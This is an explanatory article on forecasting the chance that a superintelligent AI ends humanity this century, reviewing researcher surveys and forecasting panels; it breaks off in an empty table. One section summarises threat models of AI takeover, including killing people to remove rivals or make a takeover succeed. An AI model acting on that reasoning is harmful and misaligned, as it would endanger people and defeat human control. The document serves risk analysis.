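# The probability of a superintelligent AI within a century that prefers a world without humans

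## The question and the quantities it involves

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in practically all cognitive tasks. People have worried about how such a system would treat humans since the early years of computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In this century, researchers, forecasters and philosophers have begun to estimate the probability of this danger, and their estimates differ widely.

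Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some comes from people answering different questions with the same words. The question therefore must be stated precisely: how likely is it that within the next hundred years someone builds a superintelligent AI that prefers a world without humans, and that no humans survive it?

### Three links

For that to happen, someone must first build a superintelligence (arrival, or A). The AI must then pursue aims incompatible with human survival or control, and have the power to act on them (misalignment, or M). Finally, the outcome must leave no humans alive (extinction, or E). The chance of the whole chain, the joint probability, is a product:

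joint probability = p(A) × p(M given A) × p(E given M)

In an invented example, someone thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, a 20% chance of being misaligned and powerful if it arrives, and a 50% chance of ending humanity if it is both. The joint probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8%. The other 92% covers very different futures: 20% in which superintelligence doesn't arrive this century, 64% in which it arrives but isn't both misaligned and powerful, and 8% in which a misaligned AI prevails but some people survive.

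The expected number of deaths is the joint probability multiplied by the number of people alive. With 8 billion people and a joint probability of 8%, that is 640 million. This figure is an average over possible futures. No single future contains 640 million deaths from this cause, because either every step in the chain occurs and everyone dies, or some step doesn't occur. Deaths are only one of several ways to count the loss.

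The word "given" marks a conditional probability, the chance of one thing supposing that another has happened. p(M given A) is the chance that A and M both happen divided by the chance that A happens, here 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities of the links gives the correct result even if the links are not independent, as long as each later probability is estimated for worlds in which the earlier links held. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne), a philosophical taxonomy of the ways humanity might survive AI, illustrates this with a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. The castaway's chances depend on how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not, and a storm that keeps one boat in port may well keep the other there too. Similarly, if superintelligence is most likely to arrive in a hurried race between companies, p(M given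 A) should reflect the hurry.

Adding a further condition changes the probability again. A contributor to the online discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* considers the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon and under present conditions. This condition is narrower than A, which also includes worlds where researchers solve the safety problem first or governments force a long delay. A person could consistently put the chance of doom at 60% under the narrow condition and 20% under the broad one.

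The middle link requires both bad aims and enough power. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates two open questions: how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. A reader who doubts either condition will give a low p(M given A). The chain also leaves out people who use AI as a weapon. If a terrorist group killed everyone with an AI-designed virus, most people would call it an AI catastrophe, but the AI's own preferences would have played no part in it.

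### What "preferring a world without humans" can mean

We can say that an AI prefers or aims at something without implying that it has feelings. A chess program "prefers" winning positions in that it ranks moves by where they lead and plays the best one, and nobody supposes that it dislikes its opponent. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* similarly notes that talk of AI goals tends to bring to mind human-like motives and evil grins, but that a system can be described as aiming at some state of the world without them. In this sense, an AI could prefer a world without humans in three ways.

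A superintelligent AI could want humans gone as an end in itself. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists this among the reasons an AI might kill people.

The AI could want something else and remove humans because they threaten it. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, which could rival the first even if humanity alone might not. Getting rid of people is probably easier for the AI than making everything it builds robust against whatever they produce next. Redwood Research adds that killing large numbers of people might make a takeover more likely to succeed.

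A superintelligent AI could also have no view about humans and use up what they need. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs do not care about people and turn the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The standard objection is that humans are far cleverer than cows but have not killed them all. Soares replies that the number of horses fell sharply once people had cars. He thinks cows are still here partly because nobody yet knows how to take one apart and reassemble the pieces into something more useful.

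Most published arguments concern threat and indifference rather than a wish for human absence as such. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes an idea behind much of the concern, that superintelligent agents would hold great power and flawed objectives could by default give them incentives to take control away from people. Those incentives don't depend on a wish for human absence. Anyone arguing from such a wish would have to explain why training should produce that particular aim out of a vast number of possible ones. The arguments from threat and indifference require only an aim that people might obstruct, or one that consumes land, energy and materials without limit, and a great many aims fit that description.

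The arguments are weaker at the last step, from M to E. An AI that sees people as a threat could disarm them and let them live. An AI that is nearly indifferent to people might still care a little, and Redwood Research suggests that a little could be enough to keep humans alive, or that other powerful parties, such as aliens it might one day meet, could give it a reason to spare them. Much then depends on how much the AI would sacrifice by sparing people. The sacrifice looks tiny compared with everything a superintelligence could eventually reach, but it may not be tiny during a takeover, or during a war between rival AI systems in which a few days decide the winner. Two people can therefore agree completely about A and M and still give very different values for p(E given M).

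### Four outcomes and three levels of AI

Extinction means that no humans survive. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not anyone dies. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Forecasting panels define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

These quantities overlap but are not identical. As an example, a hypothetical forecaster, Ana, divides the century's possible outcomes into mutually exclusive cases, in which any mass deaths happen within five years. Her numbers are invented.

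| Case | Chance | Extinction | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control and nobody survives | 4% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes control, kills half of humanity and rules the rest | 3% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes control and few people die | 5% | no | yes | yes | no |
| A human tyranny uses AI to make itself permanent | 3% | no | no | yes | no |
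| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity; the rest recover | 6% | no | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 79% | no | no | no | no |
| **Ana's total** | | **4%** | **12%** | **15%** | **13%** |

Asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe, Ana could answer 4%, 12%, 13% or 15% and be telling the truth each time.

Ana's table treats every permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe, which some would dispute. Cappelen and colleagues define "existential risk" as extinction, near-extinction (a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years) or loss of autonomy, where people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude mere loss of control, where AI systems hold political power but leave individuals a good deal of freedom. Under their definition, whether Ana's third row counts depends on how the AI governs. They also note that doom is less probable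 the more strictly it is defined.

Arrival also needs a definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in the AI Impacts project's surveys of researchers, means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in practically all cognitive tasks. HLMI and superintelligence could each exist without the other, because HLMI includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery and requires machines to cost less than workers. A superintelligence could run in a data centre with no robot able to fix a pipe, while machines slightly better and cheaper than workers at everything would qualify as HLMI without being superintelligent.

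How far superintelligence lies beyond AGI is disputed. One argument for a short gap is that AI at roughly human level could improve itself recursively by doing AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next, and growth could become exponential. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the objection that the concept of superintelligence makes no sense, because intelligence may be a bundle of separate capacities with no overall quantity for a machine to have more of. In reply, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that one can at least imagine a mind with ordinary human thoughts running a trillion times faster. They also argue that the danger may not require superintelligence, because millions of human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems might be enough.

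For this reason, many estimates use AGI or HLMI as a stand-in for A. This works if all the links use the same stand-in and the same dates. Multiplying the probability that AGI arrives by the probability that a superintelligence is misaligned does not give the probability of a misaligned AGI or of a misaligned superintelligence. Mismatched time horizons can also mislead. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and a probability over that span will normally be higher than the probability over a century.

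### What kind of number this is

For a coin toss or a car insurance policy, a probability can be a frequency, the share of past cases in which the event occurred. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that this definition doesn't work for human extinction, which has never happened. People instead report a degree of belief. Someone who says 8% is as confident that the event will happen as they would be of blindly drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 8 of them red.

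Degrees of belief can be poorly founded. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) writes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, on people who offer such numbers: "They're just giving you their gut feeling." Hinton gives numbers himself, so he evidently sees some value in them. Such estimates can still be held to some standards. Ana's probability of extinction, for example, cannot exceed her probability of existential catastrophe. A forecaster whose 10% predictions on ordinary questions come true about a tenth of the time has also shown some skill, though it is uncertain whether that skill carries over to an event without precedent.

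The mean and median of people's probability estimates can differ widely. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 60%. The median, the middle answer, is 4%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 15%, higher than four of the five answers. Answers about unlikely disasters tend to be skewed this way because nobody can go below zero, while a few people go very high and pull the mean up. If the last person moved from 60% to 95%, the mean would rise to 22% but the median wouldn't change. The median better describes a typical respondent. Someone who trusts all five equally and wants to calculate an expected loss should use the mean, because expected loss is proportional to probability and the high answers account for most of it.

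Multiplying the average probabilities for each link can also give a different result from averaging each person's joint probability. If one person gives 0.9 to each of two links and another gives 0.1 to each, the average for each link is 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.25. Their joint probabilities are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41.

### The term p(doom)

In conversation, people usually reduce all of this to one figure, p(doom), where "p( )" is mathematical notation for "the probability of". The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for the so-called rationalist community, whose members take a close interest in reasoning and AI risk. It was shorthand there and among AI researchers until 2023, when the release of GPT-4 and public warnings from Hinton and other prominent scientists brought it into the newspapers.

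The term "p(doom)" has never had a fixed meaning. Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of its meanings: the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI if it arrives, or shortly after superintelligence if it arrives. King notes that some people also include nuclear war and climate change. He wants the term dropped, partly because giving a high number has become a way to show membership in a group. Scribner also found in 2026 that usage varied, with some speakers meaning literal extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

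A comment under King's essay gives an imagined example of how this goes wrong. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob, who means extinction, says his is 5% and that building AI is worth the risk. He also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it, but Alice concludes that he puts it at 5%. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a commenter proposed replacing the term with p(AGI) and p(doom given AGI). That separates out the probability that AGI arrives, but it would not have helped Alice and Bob, who agree about nearly everything except what "doom" means.

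## Surveys of AI researchers

Most published estimates from AI researchers come from a series of surveys that Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The newest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3%. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines better and cheaper than human workers at every task will exist by 2042.

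AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents publish academic AI research and don't represent the whole industry. Their answers were nearly two years old when the results appeared, so the 2042 forecast reflects opinion in late 2024.

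### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can track opinion over time. The two date columns below show when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Answers from | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations automatable | Median risk answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
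| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 | 5% (extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 5% (extinction or severe disempowerment) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% (same question as 2022) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% (same question as 2022) |

The combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time. The other 19 reflect a change of opinion, most of it between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, the surveys didn't follow a fixed group. AI Impacts invited researchers from two conferences in the first two rounds and from six venues in the last two.

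The median risk doubled from 5% to 10%, but the underlying change may be small. People answer questions like this in round numbers, so the median is usually 5% or 10%, rarely anything between, and it jumps to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least 10%, depending on the question. In 2024 the figure was 51% across the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, which 1,489 people answered. The mean for the general question rose much less than the median, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

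A sizeable minority pulls the mean above the median: in 2024, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

Some researchers who give a high probability of an extremely bad outcome are optimistic about AI overall. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

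### How many forecasts become one date

AI Impacts asks when HLMI will arrive in two ways. Some respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others give the chance that it will exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each respondent gives three points on a graph of probability against time.

AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points, giving a curve that rises from zero today towards 100%. The combined forecast is the mean of these curves in each future year. The published date is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%.

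The date when the combined curve reaches 50% can differ from the date the typical respondent would give. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2060 at 60%, 50% and 10%. The median respondent's date for a 50% chance is 2060, but the mean probability for that year is 40%, so the combined curve reaches 50% some time later. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 100 years, while the combined curve took about 120 years to reach 50%.

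The form of the question also affects the result. In 2016, respondents who estimated how likely an event was by given years implied later dates than those who estimated when the same event would reach given probabilities. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalyzed the 2023 data, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces his report and open-source code that anyone can use to analyze the same answers in other ways.

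The arrival question has two limitations as an estimate of p(A), the chance that superintelligence arrives. First, AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a person who expects a great war or a long ban on AI development would have to lower the figure. Second, HLMI is only a stand-in for superintelligence.

In the 2016 round, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Respondents were more doubtful about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Half gave the argument for it a 40% or lower chance of being broadly correct, and 29% gave it more than 60%. If these researchers are right, HLMI would probably lead to much more powerful technology within a generation, but perhaps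 not within months.

### What each risk question measures

Every respondent to the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes on the scale of extinction. In one, they divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was about extinction or severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts assigned each respondent one of three wordings.

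| Question | Median, 2023 | Assumes HLMI exists | Covers deliberate misuse by people | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | no | yes | none |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | no | no | none |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | no | yes | 100 years |
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad" in the long run | 5% | yes | yes | none |

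The first question is unconditional, so respondents have to allow for the chance that powerful AI never arrives. Their answers therefore already include the probability of arrival, and multiplying by it again would count it twice. The question also covers more than extinction caused by misaligned AI, because deliberate misuse and permanent disempowerment with survivors both count.

A survey question about human inability to control AI excludes deliberate misuse. The probability it measures is close to the probability that powerful AI arrives and is misaligned, p(A) × p(M given A). The differences are that the AI need not be a superintelligence and that the outcome must be at least as bad as permanent disempowerment.

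The third wording adds a deadline of a century but includes misuse again. It comes closest to asking whether a superintelligence will end humanity within a hundred years, but it also covers weaker AI and disempowerment with survivors. If the median for the whole category is 5% and respondents were consistent, their median for a superintelligence ending humanity is at most 5%. AI Impacts didn't ask how much of the 5% they assigned to the other cases, so the survey doesn't show how far below 5% that median is.

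The HLMI question is conditional on HLMI arriving, so it is correct to multiply its answers by the probability of arrival. The median answers need careful interpretation because the median for each outcome can come from a different respondent. In 2016, the medians for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. They add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%.

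None of the four questions isolates p(E given M), the chance that nobody survives a misaligned and powerful AI. Two researchers could both answer 10% to the control question even if one expects such an AI to rule over surviving humans and the other expects it to kill everyone.

The medians are also inconsistent. Catastrophe through inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances, so it can't be more probable, but respondents gave it a median of 10%, against 5% for the whole category. The means differ in the same direction, at 19.4% and 16.2%. Different people answered each wording, so no individual contradicted themselves. The same thing happened in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested it could be due to chance, because only about 150 people had answered each version, or to a well-known error of judgement in which a specific story seems more likely than the general category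 it belongs to. The difference is harder to attribute to chance now that it has appeared twice. It means that a few words in a question can shift the median by a factor of two.

### An earlier survey that separated the steps

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that distinguished more clearly between the arrival of HLMI, superintelligence and catastrophe. They wrote to 549 people and received 170 replies. They defined HLMI as a machine able to match or outdo a typical person in most jobs, a lower threshold than AI Impacts used. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

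They next asked how soon superintelligence, which they described as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, would follow HLMI. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. Finally, they asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome. On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst, an existential catastrophe.

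The 18% assumes that HLMI arrives. The median forecast is a 90% chance of HLMI by 2075, so the probability that it arrives by then and eventually leads to catastrophe is about 16%. This figure is rough because it combines a median with a mean. Multiplying by the chance of superintelligence as well would be wrong, because the 18% is an average over all futures with HLMI, including any in which machines never become much more capable than people.

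Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, whose answers differed greatly. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, the largest group, put the probability of catastrophe at 24% on average, compared with 8% among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Inviting a different mix of people could have halved the overall average.

### Who answers and who doesn't

AI Impacts avoids part of this problem by inviting everyone from a fixed list of venues whose address it can find. But the response rate has fallen in every round, and in 2024 nine out of ten people invited didn't answer.

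A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected to the 15% response rate of the 2023 round. The commenter wrote that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks of AI and may never have opened the survey, which would make the published risk figures too high. AI Impacts had taken steps to limit this kind of bias, and it found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

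The check makes some distortions unlikely. For example, if students worried more than professors and also replied far more often, the difference in response rates should have shown up. But a researcher who finds the subject silly and one who worries about it may look identical in all of AI Impacts' records, and only the worried one might reply.

Nonresponse bias could have a large effect on the mean. Suppose the tenth who replied in 2024 averaged 18.3% and everyone else would have averaged 2%. The mean for all those invited would then be 0.1 × 18.3% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the others would have averaged 12%, it would be 12.6%. Nobody has shown that the nonrespondents are as unworried as in the first case, and they could even be more worried than those who replied. The response data aren't enough to tell.

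The sample probably also includes too few staff of the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts acknowledges this and explains that these companies have published less and less at the venues where it finds researchers' addresses. This probably makes the survey's arrival dates later. In interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities about AI that automates AI research, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The effect on the answers about risk is harder to guess. Company researchers know the newest systems best, but their salaries and shares depend on building more of them, and some of the most worried have left.

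Forecasts also differed by region, at least in 2016, even though the respondents published at the same conferences. Those from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. That gap is wider than the change in the combined forecast over the whole series of surveys.

### Two arrival questions, 56 years apart

The most awkward result in the AI Impacts series comes from asking some respondents about HLMI and others about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post, notes that the second group has tended to give significantly later dates. In 2024 the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

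The definitions imply the reverse. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Slow adoption can't explain the later forecasts for full automation, because both questions are about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them.

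AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how it asks the questions may contribute. The two questions are introduced differently. Before estimating when full automation will arrive, respondents consider several particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and name one they expect to be among the last automated. People who have just thought about surgeons may well give a later date than those who have thought about "every task" in the abstract. It's unclear which approach produces better forecasts. Considering particular jobs can reveal real obstacles that an abstract question hides, but it can also make people forget that a machine able to do AI research might soon help automate surgery.

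The gap is a serious problem for a forecast of the next twenty years, but it matters less over a century, because both combined curves pass 50% before 2126. Suppose the HLMI curve reaches 85% by then and the curve for full automation reaches 55%. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive would get a risk of 4.3% from the first curve and 2.8% from the second. The difference between the risk wordings has a larger effect, a factor of two.

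### Does the question invite a high answer?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the way the 2023 survey asked about extinction itself promotes the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. The article connects this with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Critics in the article say that focusing on speculative disasters draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

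Survey answers may overstate very small probabilities. Few people who have never considered a probability will answer a serious question about it with 0%, and 1% and 5% are both easy ways to say "unlikely". Someone who means one in ten thousand has to type 0.01%, which looks odd.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to critics of the surveys by pointing out that the four questions produced similar answers. In 2023, three of the medians were 5% and the other was 10%. Everyone who completed the survey answered two of the four questions, so the result doesn't depend on a small subset of respondents or a single wording. The question about HLMI is particularly useful because it presents extremely good outcomes as prominently as extremely bad ones, and its median was still 5%.

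The agreement among answers to the four questions is better evidence against the complaint about loaded wording than against the one about small probabilities. People given five boxes to fill in tend to put something in each, and 5% is a natural amount for the one they consider least likely. All four questions also asked for percentages. The typical respondent will write about 5% under several descriptions of the catastrophe, but a respondent with no firm view might do the same.

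Other answers in the series suggest that many respondents don't treat extinction as their main worry. In 2024, 83% thought AI making false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. Some researchers who survey the field think policymakers and AI researchers should work together on the risks that already trouble the public instead of speculating about future ones.

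The 3% and the 10% come from different samples and different questions, so they can both be right. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe some decades from now and still worry more about fake videos at the next election. But someone who compared risks by multiplying probability by loss would worry more about a 10% chance of losing everything than about nearly anything else. Either most of these researchers don't compare risks that way, or their percentages are rougher estimates than they appear.

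### How much the respondents know about the subject

Researchers can publish work on AI without having thought about whether it might escape human control. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers rated themselves moderately familiar with AI safety on average, on a scale from "not familiar at all" to having worked on it. The description they saw was broad and included making systems more robust and trustworthy, so someone who had only worked on reliable image recognition could have claimed some familiarity.

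A later survey, emailed to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or an accepted paper, tested knowledge of particular ideas. Of the 111 who took part, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This idea underlies most arguments that a superintelligence would threaten people even without a goal of harming them. The participants least worried about catastrophe were the least familiar with such concepts.

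One explanation is that learning the arguments makes researchers worry more. Another is that people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, while those who find it unconvincing may stop early. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Most AI researchers haven't studied how a capable AI might become dangerous, which weakens any appeal to the authority of the field as a whole, whether to argue that the risk is high or low. They also aren't trained forecasters, and the forecasting panels that score their members' predictions have given lower estimates.

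Many AI researchers support more work on safety. In 2016, 47% of survey respondents wanted society to give AI safety higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reported a figure of 68%, and 72% of respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey supported more safety research. Respondents were divided on the speed of development. When asked which global pace over the following five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

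### A small survey from October 2026

In a newer survey, run online from 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. The survey is much smaller than those by AI Impacts, and even with a perfectly random sample, percentages near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. But Cybernews asked about superintelligence by name, defining it as a system that would considerably exceed the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields.

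Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 5.9% thought such a system already existed, while 20.6% expected one in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. Respondents expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) much sooner, defined here as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Some 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and a further 43.7% expected it within five years, yet 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The AGI figures can't be added to the HLMI series, because Cybernews' definition leaves out physical work and doesn't mention cost.

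Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. People may use "plausible" for probabilities as different as 2% and 40%, so the combined 64% of respondents can't be read as a 64% chance of such a risk. Similarly, the 9.7% who expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative are a share of respondents, while AI Impacts' median of 10% is a probability. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance would normally not be among the 9.7%, because they think it probably won't happen.

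Nearly four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. On 7 November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the same survey, with the higher figure also including those who wanted a complete stop.

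## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments and expert panels require more from participants than surveys, which people can answer in a few seconds with no follow-up. Organisers define each outcome closely enough for someone else to judge later whether it happened, collect written reasons, and often question the same people again. When a question resolves, meaning that its answer becomes known, they can score everyone who forecast it.

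The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

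The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and planned to run it for three years. It surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists about once a month. It also surveys some 1,400 members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people selected for their accurate forecasts on short-term questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of participants' reasons for their forecasts. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders expect when they warn that superintelligence is imminent.

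The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the average reflects a change of opinion rather than a change of respondents. AI Impacts' surveys can't separate the two. On a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

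### When the panel expects AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

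The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will come to agree and, if it does, put the middle date at 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a middle date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
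| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% overall in about 2058. AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, although HLMI includes physical work and must be cheaper than human workers. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, since the AI has to beat the top tenth of professionals in every desk job and a majority of panellists must agree that it does. The institute planned to run LEAP for only three years, so a vote in 2050 is partly hypothetical.

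Forecasts of what a panel will later say are easy to misread. A prediction that 30% of panellists will describe progress as rapid is different from a 30% chance of rapid progress, because the forecaster may be quite sure that progress will be moderate and that a minority will call it rapid anyway. Readers found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented an earlier question of this kind, and comments on its post *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute corrected both the post and the underlying report. The AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

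Forecasts on one question in the same round looked too cautious before the round had closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task an AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds of reaching it by 2028. Eight hours is about 2.6 times the May record, which had just doubled the previous one.

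Forecasters on Metaculus, a public website that scores its users' predictions, expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. On 26 July 2026 the site showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that estimates based on Metaculus-style criteria have shortened from about fifty years to about five, even where the criteria include robotics.

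Part of the gap between 2032 and 2050 probably comes from the definitions. An AI could pass a fixed set of tests and still be worse at tax law than the best tax lawyers. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in these. The gap matters less over a century, because both groups put most of the probability before 2100. Neither definition requires superintelligence, so both sets of dates are only indirect evidence about p(A).

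### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In the panel's next round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They did this for each of two versions of 2030 described by the institute. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

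| AI-caused global catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
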